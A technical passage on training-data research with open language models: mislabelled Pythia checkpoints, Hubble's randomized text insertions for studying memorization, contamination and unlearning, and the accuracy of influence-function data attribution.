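In upload 4, the similarity between the standard model and the finished deduplicated one is above 0.99. Two separate runs would probably be much less similar. In the 70-million-parameter control, similarity had already fallen to 0.93 after 1,000 steps, even with the same starting weights and the right corpus. The current 2.8-billion-parameter twins therefore look like a single run published under two names, which would also explain why their p-values for the standard order are so similar.

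If so, the finished standard model's name is roughly accurate, because its training run used the standard Pile. The suite then lacks a current 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on deduplicated data.

EleutherAI was repairing the corrupt files when the author wrote. The repair would restore the standard model's checkpoints but would not make the other model deduplicated. A copy of the front page of EleutherAI's repository, stored by ecosyste.ms in March 2025, lists no correction, but it predates Kuditipudi and colleagues' paper. The page for *Pythia-14M-deduped*, a smaller model that EleutherAI renamed in 2026, lists changes to the suite but covers only the earlier retraining.

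### Faults at other sizes

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, found a different problem in Pythia-1B. They compared the weights of neighbouring checkpoints to study how well a model's recent changes predict its next ones. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 were nearly the same, but those at step 116,000 came from a different run.

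The error has been there since the first upload, and users can't fix it because the correct weights are not in the release. Wang and colleagues excluded every measurement that involved this checkpoint. In a study of when abilities appear, the wrong weights could look like a sudden change that reverses 1,000 steps later. The error doesn't affect studies of the finished model.

EleutherAI has corrected the labels of two smaller models, which it added after the original release. According to *Pythia Paths*, a third-party guide to the suite, the models published as the standard 14-million-parameter and 31-million-parameter versions had been trained on the deduplicated Pile. In late February 2026, EleutherAI gave them names ending in "deduped" and published standard models under the original names.

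This error affects PolyPythias, the study that retrained small Pythia models with new seeds. At these two sizes, it compared an original model trained on the deduplicated Pile with nine repeats trained on the standard Pile. Differences between the original and the repeats could therefore come from the data as well as the seed. Comparisons among the nine repeats are still valid.

### Which published results are affected

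Both 2.8-billion-parameter models were apparently trained on the same corpus, so results that used this pair to test deduplication are not valid. The Pythia paper's benchmark comparison therefore has seven useful pairs instead of eight, unless EleutherAI used correct internal files. The main findings about the twins still hold because they come from other sizes. They include EleutherAI's memorization counts and Duan and colleagues' membership-inference scores, both for the 12-billion-parameter models.

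Some researchers may have compared a model with itself. Depending on which kind of file they downloaded, the "standard" model at a given step could be an exact copy of the "deduplicated" one, so they would find that deduplication has no effect. With the other kind, they would have compared an almost finished model with a partly trained one, and any difference would reflect the amount of training. Papers rarely report which kind of file they used, so readers often can't tell which of these happened.

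Duan and colleagues' membership-inference study also included the 2.8-billion pair, and there the label causes a second problem. They tested deduplicated models at step 99,000, by which point a model trained on the standard Pile has covered only 62% of its corpus. Of the texts that occur once and supposedly belonged to its training data, about 38% would not have come up yet. If the method scored 0.60 on texts the model had really seen, the measured score would be:

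0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.56

Membership inference would therefore look weaker on the "deduplicated" model for reasons unrelated to deduplication. *MoPe* chose its checkpoints the same way, so any result it reports for this model has the same flaw.

The forecasts in Biderman and colleagues' memorization study are less of a concern because the 2.8-billion model used to identify 66% of the passages its 12-billion counterpart would memorize was the standard one. Even if its weights came from the mislabelled run, that run trained on the standard Pile. Studies of how memorization grows across the deduplicated models, such as those of Prashanth and Chen and their colleagues, are more likely to be affected. Their 2.8-billion model would have trained on each unrepeated text about 0.9 times on average, rather than the assumed 1.45. That could make it seem to memorize a smaller share of rare text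 than a model of its size should. Their results for the smallest and largest models don't depend on this.

Two separate runs on the standard Pile would still be useful, because they would show how much models differ when trained on the same corpus. EleutherAI may have a second run to publish, since its repository links to separate training logs for the two 2.8-billion-parameter models. But all the original Pythia models used the same seed, so such a pair would differ mostly because of rounding and other small numerical differences, and would probably underestimate the variation between runs with different seeds. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection is better for measuring that variation, and at 160 million parameters it includes runs that change only the data order or only the starting weights.

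The older v0 pair is the best substitute for testing deduplication at 2.8 billion parameters. According to the list of changes on EleutherAI's page for its 14-million-parameter model, the v0 models at this size differ from the current ones only in using a different implementation of attention and lacking the checkpoints before step 1,000. EleutherAI found that retraining the suite did not change benchmark scores.

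### Checks before using a pair

The easiest check is to compare the files' SHA-256 digests, which are strings of characters computed from each file's contents. Hugging Face publishes one for each weights file, as on the page for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b*. If the weights files of two twins or two checkpoints have the same digest, the files are identical. Different digests don't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in another format changes the digest. Researchers should also record the exact version they downloaded, since EleutherAI has replaced files without changing the model's name.

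Comparing the weights themselves also catches near-copies. The v0 twins at 2.8 billion parameters had a similarity of 0.99 at step 1,000, 0.48 at step 16,000 and 0.43 at the end, so a finished pair with a similarity above 0.99 is suspicious. Within one model, each checkpoint should be close to its neighbours, and a departure from this pattern reveals the fault in Pythia-1B.

Neither check can show which corpus a model trained on. The data-order test is the best option for that. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed about 75 minutes on one A100 GPU to run a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a million short sequences, so the 100,000 they used for each Pythia model would take under ten minutes. The test should detect the order of the model's own corpus but not its twin's. Models below about a billion parameters may need more sequences, because they retain weaker traces of the training order.

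The test also needs a reference model, and the suspect twin is a bad choice. If the two models are copies, their likelihoods cancel out and the test cannot detect anything. A safer choice is a model of similar size that has already passed the test on the other corpus. For the standard order at 2.8 billion parameters, that could be the older deduplicated model.

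## Randomized insertions: Hubble's standard and perturbed models

Even correctly labelled pairs of Pythia models can't show how many copies of a text a model needs to memorize it, because widely copied texts may also be easier to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this confound in *HUBBLE* by inserting each text into the training data a randomly chosen number of times.

### Why random assignment helps

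In an ordinary corpus, comparing texts that have many copies with texts that have none measures a sum:

observed difference = effect of the copies + difference the two groups would have shown anyway

If a random draw decides how many copies each text gets, simple and difficult texts are equally likely to get 256 copies. Apart from the number of copies, the groups then differ only by chance, and the second term shrinks towards zero as the groups grow. This holds even if researchers don't know what makes a text easy to predict.

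With Hubble, researchers can compare, within a perturbed model, inserted texts with similar texts that the random draw left out. They can also compare how the perturbed model and its standard counterpart handle the same text. The two comparisons can give different results. The perturbed models assign a higher likelihood than the standard ones even to invented biographies that the draw left out, because they learned the template from the inserted biographies. Comparing only the perturbed and standard models would count this as memorization, a mistake that researchers can avoid by using the left-out biographies as the baseline.

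### The models and the inserted texts

The core of the suite is eight models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus (100 or 500 billion tokens) and condition (standard or perturbed). They use a slightly modified version of Meta's Llama 3 architecture. The base corpus is filtered, deduplicated web text from the DataComp-LM project, and the smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the shuffled larger one.

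| Risk | Inserted texts | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages of 1,000 characters from popular and obscure Project Gutenberg books and recent Wikipedia articles; one of two sentences with the same meaning | Likelihood of the passage; preference for the inserted sentence |
| Privacy | Invented biographies; openings of European Court of Human Rights cases; chats under random usernames | Filling in personal details; matching usernames to personalities |
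| Benchmark contamination | Questions with their answers from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande | Accuracy on the inserted questions |

The team assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller datasets used only some of these counts). It put fewer texts in the higher groups to save space, but texts with 256 copies, which make up under 4% of the inserted texts, still account for about half of all insertions. The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. These shares are far below the 3% at which Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated text damaged general performance. The perturbed models did about as well as the matching standard models on general benchmarks.

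### How the team inserted a text

Hubble's training sequences are 2,048 tokens long, like Pythia's. Each sequence contains several documents joined end to end, with a marker after each document. To insert a text, a program picks a sequence from the standard run and puts the text between two of its documents, with markers on both sides so that it looks like any other document. The program then trims the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the inserted text.

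No sequence receives more than one insertion. In the 100-billion-token runs, the program changed 1.67% of sequences, or about 17 of the 1,024 in each batch. The twins otherwise train on the same sequences in the same order, so their training differs much less than that of the Pythia twins.

Inserted texts are never split between two training sequences, as long web pages may be. This may make them slightly easier to memorize than natural texts.

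### Removing existing copies

The duplicate counts would be wrong if the base corpus already contained the texts, so the team searched the corpus for exact matches and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. For texts of up to 40 tokens, it searched for the whole text. For a longer text of n tokens, it searched for runs of n/2 tokens, starting a new run every n/4 tokens. Because test questions are often short, this method would have removed many unrelated documents, so the team instead dropped any question that already appeared in the corpus.

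Wei and colleagues checked the matches by hand and found that nearly all were real, but this check doesn't measure how many copies the search missed. For a 200-token passage, the program looks for three overlapping runs of 100 tokens, and two changed words in the right places are enough to keep all three from matching. Old books circulate in editions with different spelling and punctuation, so some near-copies of the Gutenberg passages probably remain. Because passages were assigned at random, these near-copies are equally likely in every group. They may make the difference between zero copies and one harder to detect, but they can't make extra copies seem to matter when they don't.

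### Checking for interference

Each perturbed model contains thousands of experiments, and the results are valid only if the experiments don't affect one another. To check this, the team trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with the insertions for only one of the three risks. When tested on that risk, each performed like the model with all the insertions.

This rules out large effects between kinds of text but not within one kind, and the team found one within ELLie, a benchmark about sentences with omitted words. Many ELLie questions share a first sentence, and the random draw put some of these in the zero-copy group and others in groups with many copies. The perturbed models got more than half of the zero-copy questions right, while the standard models got almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie can't be used to study how corpus size affects memorization.

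### Diluting a text in a larger corpus

The 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token corpora received the same insertions. On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus than in the one trained on the smaller. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus.

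Comparing two corpus sizes establishes the direction of the effect, but not that memorization depends only on relative frequency. The released models would allow a rough test. In the larger corpus, 64 copies come to about 13 per 100 billion tokens, so if only relative frequency matters, texts with 64 copies there should be memorized slightly less than texts with 16 copies in the smaller corpus.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had earlier found dilution for benchmark questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, inserted questions from seven benchmarks between 4 and 144 times at random positions, and held back 10,000 questions for comparison. They measured the amount of training in multiples of the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

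Twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in a 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but the gain was too small to detect at 15 times that amount. Larger models gained more from contamination. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

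These two effects work against each other when developers scale up both model and data. The table shows the gain from four copies when the data grew in proportion to the model.

| Model size | Accuracy on held-back questions | Accuracy after four copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 5.9 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 11.0 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 15.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 15.6 |

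So a larger corpus doesn't reduce memorization if the model grows at the same rate. Many developers now train on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla rule suggests, which favours dilution. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run.

### Early and late insertion

The team also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with all the insertions in one half or one quarter of the run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of the inserted texts on the team's tests. When they came only in the last quarter, that model memorized more than the regular perturbed model, whose insertions were spread over the whole run.

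Wei and colleagues used checkpoints to show how this happens, tracking memorization of Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences that each had 256 copies in the training data. In all four quarter runs, memorization rose while the model trained on the copies, peaked once it had trained on the last one, and then declined.

This is stronger evidence for the recency effect than Pythia's data order provides, because the team controlled when the texts appeared. The best comparison is between the first-quarter and last-quarter models, which saw the same number of copies at the same spacing. The regular perturbed model differs from the last-quarter model in both timing and spacing, since the last-quarter model's copies are four times as dense. As in Pythia, the falling learning rate could explain part of the difference in both comparisons.

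Bordt and colleagues found similar forgetting in a larger model. They took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained it four times on the questions from four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued ordinary training for 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining run, and 87% of the gain disappeared. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model followed almost the same forgetting curve over about a sixth as many tokens, in proportion to its size.

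Bordt and colleagues found that in their 124-million-parameter model, even 144 copies stopped affecting accuracy after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of data. They call this complete forgetting, but accuracy can miss faint traces like those Kuditipudi and colleagues detected in Pythia.

Forgetting also depended on new data. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of contamination levelled off above zero. A developer who trains for several epochs may therefore lose some of the protection that forgetting provides, even if the sensitive text never appears again.

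Weight decay explains part of the forgetting, but both Bordt et al. and Bergsma et al. found that models forget faster than weight decay alone predicts. With Hubble's settings, weight decay leaves a little over half of an update made at the end of the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, so most of the forgetting in the timing runs must come from training on other text. In a 500-billion-token run, which has five times as many steps, only about 5% of such an update would survive.

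One of their results seems to contradict Hubble's. They sorted questions by the average position of their copies in the training run and found the strongest effect when this average was near the middle, not the end. They suggest that evenly spaced repetition helps a model remember. But an average near the middle can also come from copies clustered there. With 144 copies at random positions, the average is rarely more than 5% of the run away from the midpoint, so few heavily repeated questions had a late average. Hubble's last-quarter run, in which every copy is late, is a better test of the effect of late copies.

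### Membership inference by duplicate count

The random draw also makes Hubble a fair test of membership inference. Many earlier tests compared training texts with newer or otherwise different texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that never consult the model can then do far better than the published ones, by recognizing the differences between the two sets. In Hubble, the texts with zero copies come from the same source as the others, so there are no such differences to recognize.

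The table gives AUC scores (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for passages from obscure Gutenberg books in models trained on 500 billion tokens. The first three columns of scores use the model's loss. The last uses Min-K%++, which uses only the least probable tokens in a passage and adjusts for the model's uncertainty at each point.

| Copies | 8 billion, perturbed | 8 billion, standard | 1 billion, perturbed | 8 billion, perturbed, Min-K%++ |
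|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 | 0.504 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.730 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.999 | 0.949 |

The standard model trained on none of these passages, so its scores should all be 0.5. They range from 0.486 to 0.545, which shows how much scores vary by chance and which groups happened to contain easier passages. The perturbed model scores 0.539 on passages inserted once, but most of the excess over 0.5 probably comes from the passages themselves, since the standard model scores 0.522 on them. The gap between the two models is 0.07 at four copies and 0.24 at 16.

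Single copies are easier to detect in some other kinds of text. For the invented biographies, Min-K%++ scores 0.571 on the perturbed model and 0.500 on the standard model.

The larger model reaches a given score with fewer copies. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 0.732 at 16 copies, almost exactly what the 1-billion-parameter model scores at 64. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on their other tests.

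The number of copies a model needs to memorize a passage also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage clearly raised its likelihood. But it took at least 16 copies for the perturbed model to reproduce more of these passages word for word than the standard model did.

Hubble can also help separate the effect of the number of copies from that of a book's fame, which was not possible with Nik Khah's famous lines. The team expected models to memorize popular books better than obscure ones with the same number of inserted copies, because people discuss popular books elsewhere on the web. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. For passages like these, at least, the number of copies affects memorization much more than the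 book's fame does.

### Whether one copy is enough

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that continued training a Pythia checkpoint in two ways. The control model received the next part of the original data. The treatment model received the same data with some sequences replaced by text from web pages published after the Pile was compiled. The two models start with identical weights, and this method takes far less compute than training two models from scratch.

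They first looked at sequences that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model already reproduced. Of these, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences, or about 29 times in a full run. They examined the remaining 6% by hand. Over half were templates whose variable parts appeared in the prompt, about a fifth were variants of more common texts, and the rest followed patterns that the model could continue. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it.

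Huang and colleagues then inserted sequences exactly once and measured the longest stretch that the model could reproduce. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens at best, and only 5 when the sequence's tokens were shuffled. Larger batches shortened the stretch further, and Pythia's real batches were eight times as large. Huang and colleagues started this test without the optimizer's accumulated state, which by their own account gives the first batches too much influence, so the test should, if anything, overstate single-copy memorization.

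Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization of a long text from one copy is probably an illusion, and Hubble's weak single-copy scores are consistent with this. But both results describe the average text, and Huang and colleagues averaged over only 16 inserted sequences.

Given the same number of copies, later checkpoints also memorized longer stretches of text than earlier ones. This can be consistent with Lesci and colleagues' finding that training on a text causes the largest immediate rise in its likelihood early in the run. A good model already predicts many of the tokens in a new passage, so a smaller rise may be enough for it to reproduce the whole passage. A text seen early may therefore be less likely to be memorized, both because the model is worse at storing exact wording at that stage and because it has longer to forget it.

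The 2.8-billion-parameter model in this study was the mislabelled deduplicated one. That shouldn't bias the comparison between control and treatment, because both started from the same checkpoint. For most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues had to rebuild the missing records by training from an earlier checkpoint. Hubble should make such work easier, since its project page, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), provides these records along with the checkpoints.

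### Contaminated test questions

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Accuracy on unseen questions from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve, except for small gains on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and in some settings on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

Each WinoGrande question has a partner that differs in a word or two and has the opposite answer. Here is an invented pair: "Anna lent Maria a coat because ___ was cold" and "Anna lent Maria a coat because ___ was generous". The team inserted only one question from each pair. The perturbed models then did worse on the partner than on questions unrelated to anything they had seen, presumably because they had memorized the answer to the inserted question.

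Changing the format had a similar effect. When the team inserted WinoGrande questions as multiple choice and tested them as fill-in-the-blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

The team also trained models on reworded MMLU questions, with a different rewording for each copy, and these models scored no better than chance on the originals. Their limited training weakens this evidence. They trained on 100 billion tokens, and the standard 8-billion-parameter model with that much training scores only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A more capable model might learn more from reworded questions.

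The twins also make it possible to test ways of correcting contaminated scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert some test questions a known number of times. The developer uses these to learn how a memorized question looks in the model's probabilities, then adjusts the score:

corrected score = average of [pᵢ × qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × yᵢ]

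Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that question i was in the training data, and qᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without having seen it in training. The value of yᵢ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. The formula keeps yᵢ when the question looks clean and replaces it with qᵢ when the question looks memorized.

Researchers usually can't check such a correction because they don't know what the model would have scored without contamination. In Hubble, the standard model provides that score. The study simulated MMLU tests of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated, and measured the typical error in percentage points.

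| Contaminated questions | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| The hardest questions, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

Light contamination is hard to detect but does little damage. Correction works well for heavy random contamination, but much less well if the contaminated questions are the hardest ones, which could happen if people tend to discuss difficult questions online. Ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate the estimates of pᵢ, but the estimates of qᵢ needed several hundred. The simulation covers only exact copies, and reworded questions would be harder to recognize.

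### Removing memorized text afterwards

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget chosen texts without retraining it from scratch. Wei and colleagues tested three of them, RMU, RR and SatImp, on the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. They used each method to try to remove half of the passages and biographies that had been inserted 256 times. The goal was a model that performs like its standard twin on that half and like the original perturbed model on everything else.

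No method achieved this at any of the settings the team tried, though SatImp came closest. As the models forgot the target texts, they also forgot the other half and got worse at similar texts they had never seen. Using the texts to be kept as examples of what to preserve did not solve the problem, and RMU and RR did worse with these examples.

Without a twin, it would be hard to tell how far these methods fall short. A model that never trained on the target texts still assigns them some likelihood, and the twin provides that baseline. Without it, a low likelihood could be mistaken for success. However, texts with 256 copies are an extreme case, and the methods may work better on text that the model has memorized less strongly.

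Huang and colleagues also found that unlearning often left the memorized text recoverable and damaged the model. They think this happens because a model produces memorized text partly with its general knowledge of language. When they disrupted what the model had computed from the prompt, it still produced many tokens of the memorized passage correctly. Eichin and colleagues did erase memorized passages from a Pythia model with little damage to its general predictions, but they didn't test whether similar memorized passages survived.

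### How far to trust dilution and early placement

Wei and colleagues recommend that developers dilute sensitive text in a larger corpus and place it early in training. Their experiments support the idea that both reduce memorization on average, but developers who rely on them face several problems.

A developer who wants to place a text early in training has to find every copy of it. On the web, the same biography may appear in many wordings, and rewording offers little protection for personal details. At least for heavily repeated biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions was better than the one trained on exact copies at picking out a person's details from the name alone.

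The timing runs also used only 1-billion-parameter models. The OLMo experiment suggests that larger models need proportionally more training to forget, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus might retain more of the text inserted in the first quarter of training. Forgetting also doesn't protect inserted text from anyone who obtains a checkpoint saved soon after the insertions, when memorization peaks.

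Averages also hide differences between kinds of information. Each invented biography includes a long random identifier. For heavily repeated biographies, the models could reproduce the identifier when given the text before it, but not when given only the name. They could reconstruct email addresses in both cases. Bordt and colleagues warn that their results on forgetting concern benchmark questions and may not apply to random strings or other unique information.

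A low average can't rule out that a model has memorized a particular text. Many of Hubble's single-copy groups contain more than a thousand texts, enough to estimate an average well. But if a model reproduced none of 1,000 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. In a corpus with a million personal records, that would be 3,000 records. The tests also set only a lower limit on memorization, because a better prompt might extract more. A developer who must be sure that a model won't reveal a certain document therefore has to leave that document and its near-copies out of the training data.

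## Tracing behaviour to training data: estimates checked by retraining

Hubble started with chosen texts and measured how the models handled them. Data attribution starts with a model's output, such as a false claim about a living person, and works back to the training texts that caused it. A text counts as a cause if a model trained without it would have been less likely to produce the output. Counterfactual memorization is the special case in which the output is the training text itself.

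### Retraining without the text

The direct way to measure a text's effect on a model is to remove the text, retrain the model and compare the results. According to Biderman and colleagues' figures, one training run takes 510 GPU-hours for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 72,300 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Testing each of a run's 146 million sequences this way on the smaller model would take about 75 billion GPU-hours, or 8.5 million years on a single GPU.

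Even retraining might not give a conclusive answer, because results also vary with the seed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose comparing the range of models that training could produce with the text to the range it could produce without it. In a small regression problem, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Researchers who use Pythia can instead keep the seed and data order fixed, which removes most of the noise, but the result then applies only to that run.

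### How influence functions work

Influence functions are the standard substitute for retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, describes them as estimating the effect of a tiny increase in the weight of one training text. Extending that estimate linearly to zero weight predicts the effect of removing the text.

The derivation starts from a model at the lowest point of its training loss, where the slope is zero. If a text gets a little extra weight ε, the lowest point moves. The parameters must shift by an amount Δw that makes the slope zero again:

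H × Δw + ε × ∇ℓ = 0, so Δw = −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training text, which records how strongly each parameter affects that loss. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in every direction. Let φ be the quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on the output under investigation. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of φ gives the influence of the text:

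influence = −∇φᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ

Suppose a model has one parameter, with a gradient of 2 for the training text, a gradient of 3 for the output, and a curvature of 50. The influence is −3 × 2/50, or −0.12. Doubling the text's weight would lower the loss on the output by about 0.12, and removing the text would raise it by about the same amount. If the curvature were 5, the influence would be ten times as large. High curvature means that the rest of the training data strongly constrains the parameter, so a single text can't move it far.

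A real model's gradient has one entry per parameter, and its Hessian has one for every pair of parameters. For Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, the Hessian has about 5 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian, most often with EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and represents the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices.

### Why the assumptions fail

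A language model's loss has no single minimum, and training stops before reaching one. For example, Pythia's learning rate was still a tenth of its peak when the runs ended, so further training would have kept changing the models.

The derivation also requires the Hessian to have an inverse. It has none, because many combinations of parameters can change without affecting the loss, so the curvature in those directions is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, note that this is equivalent to penalizing the model for moving away from its current weights. A damped influence function therefore estimates how a model held near its current weights would respond, which may differ from the result of retraining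 from scratch.

The formula also leaves out data order. A text would get the same score whether the model trained on it at step 10 or step 140,000, although the Pythia and Hubble experiments show that timing matters.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a partial defence. They start from unrolled differentiation, a more expensive method that follows the effect of a text through every step of training. If r is the shift in the parameters as the text loses weight, each step of simple gradient descent changes it as follows:

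next r = (I − η × H_batch) × r + η × g

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H_batch is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. The term g is the text's share of the batch gradient, which is zero unless the text is in the batch. Each appearance of the text adds to r, and later batches shrink r in directions where their curvature is positive, much as later training makes a model forget memorized text. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions approximate the outcome of this process after long enough training, under assumptions that don't require the loss to have a single lowest point. This helps explain why the method often works better than its original derivation suggests, but the proof doesn't show how accurate the method is for a given language model.

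### Scoring the estimates

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the estimates with a limited number of retrained models. They draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its loss on a set of test texts. They also predict each loss by adding up the estimated influence of every text in the subset:

predicted loss = constant + sum of the influences of the texts in the subset

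The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses. A perfect method would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

Checking estimates by retraining still requires many training runs. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, retrained GPT-2 400 times to score estimates for 50 test items. Such tests therefore nearly always use fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a small dataset.

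Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of Pythia's 14-million-parameter model, each on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, and compared three methods of tracing behaviour to training data.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Similarity of gradients, ignoring curvature | 0.198 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 |

All three scores are low. A rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranking, and the elaborate curvature calculation in EK-FAC did little better than a simple comparison of gradients.

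The Bayesian influence function is Kreer and colleagues' own method, which avoids the Hessian altogether. It repeatedly nudges the model's weights at random while keeping them close to their trained values, and records the loss on every text after each nudge. The influence of one text on another is then:

influence = −covariance(loss on the training text, loss on the output)

If the same small changes to the model make it worse at two texts, the texts depend on the same features, and training on one should help with the other. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method linked words to their translations and numerals to their spelled-out forms.

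On the largest Pythia models tested, Kreer and colleagues' method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries. Checking its accuracy at that size by retraining would have taken too much compute. On the 14-million-parameter model, its linear datamodeling score, which measures how well estimates agree with retraining, was half that of EK-FAC, even after a wide search for good settings. It matched EK-FAC on image classifiers, but the scores of all the methods varied substantially with the random seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

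### Repeating part of Pythia's training

Restarting a run from a checkpoint with altered data takes much less compute than training from scratch. Huang and colleagues used this method to insert single sequences, and Biderman and colleagues used it in the Pythia paper to test how pronouns in the training data affect gender bias.

They restarted training of the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the run, before the end. The models saw the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did a run starting 63 billion tokens, or 21%, before the end. Retraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model for the last 7% takes roughly 2,300 GPU-hours, compared with 33,500 for a full run.

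Two benchmarks measured the effect. In WinoBias, a sentence describes two people by their occupations, and the model chooses "him" or "her" to refer to one of them. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype for that occupation, so 0.5 indicates no bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version of it.

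Stereotyped answers on WinoBias became less common at every model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of general text prediction, did not drop much.

Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the pronouns caused the change, but weaker evidence that the models lost their stereotypes. If half of the WinoBias questions have "her" as the stereotyped answer, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 and appear unbiased. The replacement made feminine pronouns far more common in all contexts, so part of the shift may be a general preference for them. Separate scores for stereotypically male and female occupations would help distinguish the two explanations.

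The experiment also can't show how biased the models would be if the whole corpus had used different pronouns, because Biderman and colleagues changed them only at the end of the run. The learning rate was near its minimum by then, which may have weakened the effect, but there was little later text to undo it. CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable. Since they altered pronouns throughout the text, the result can't be traced to particular documents.

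Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to choose which texts to change. They studied induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "A B" appeared earlier, an induction head makes B more probable after the next A. For Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated how much each training sequence contributed to these heads while the heads were forming. They then repeated that part of training with the original settings, data order and seed.

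Leaving out the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and adding extra copies of those sequences made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. The influence estimates had therefore identified text that affected when the heads formed. Much of this text was highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code.

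But the heads eventually reached about the same strength in all these runs. They also grew noticeably stronger in a run that ignored a random 95% of the sequences. These results suggest that the most influential sequences mainly affect how quickly the heads develop, although Chen, Luo and Pan describe them as necessary. A great deal of ordinary text can teach a model to continue patterns, so no small set of documents is responsible for the ability.

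### Influence changes during training

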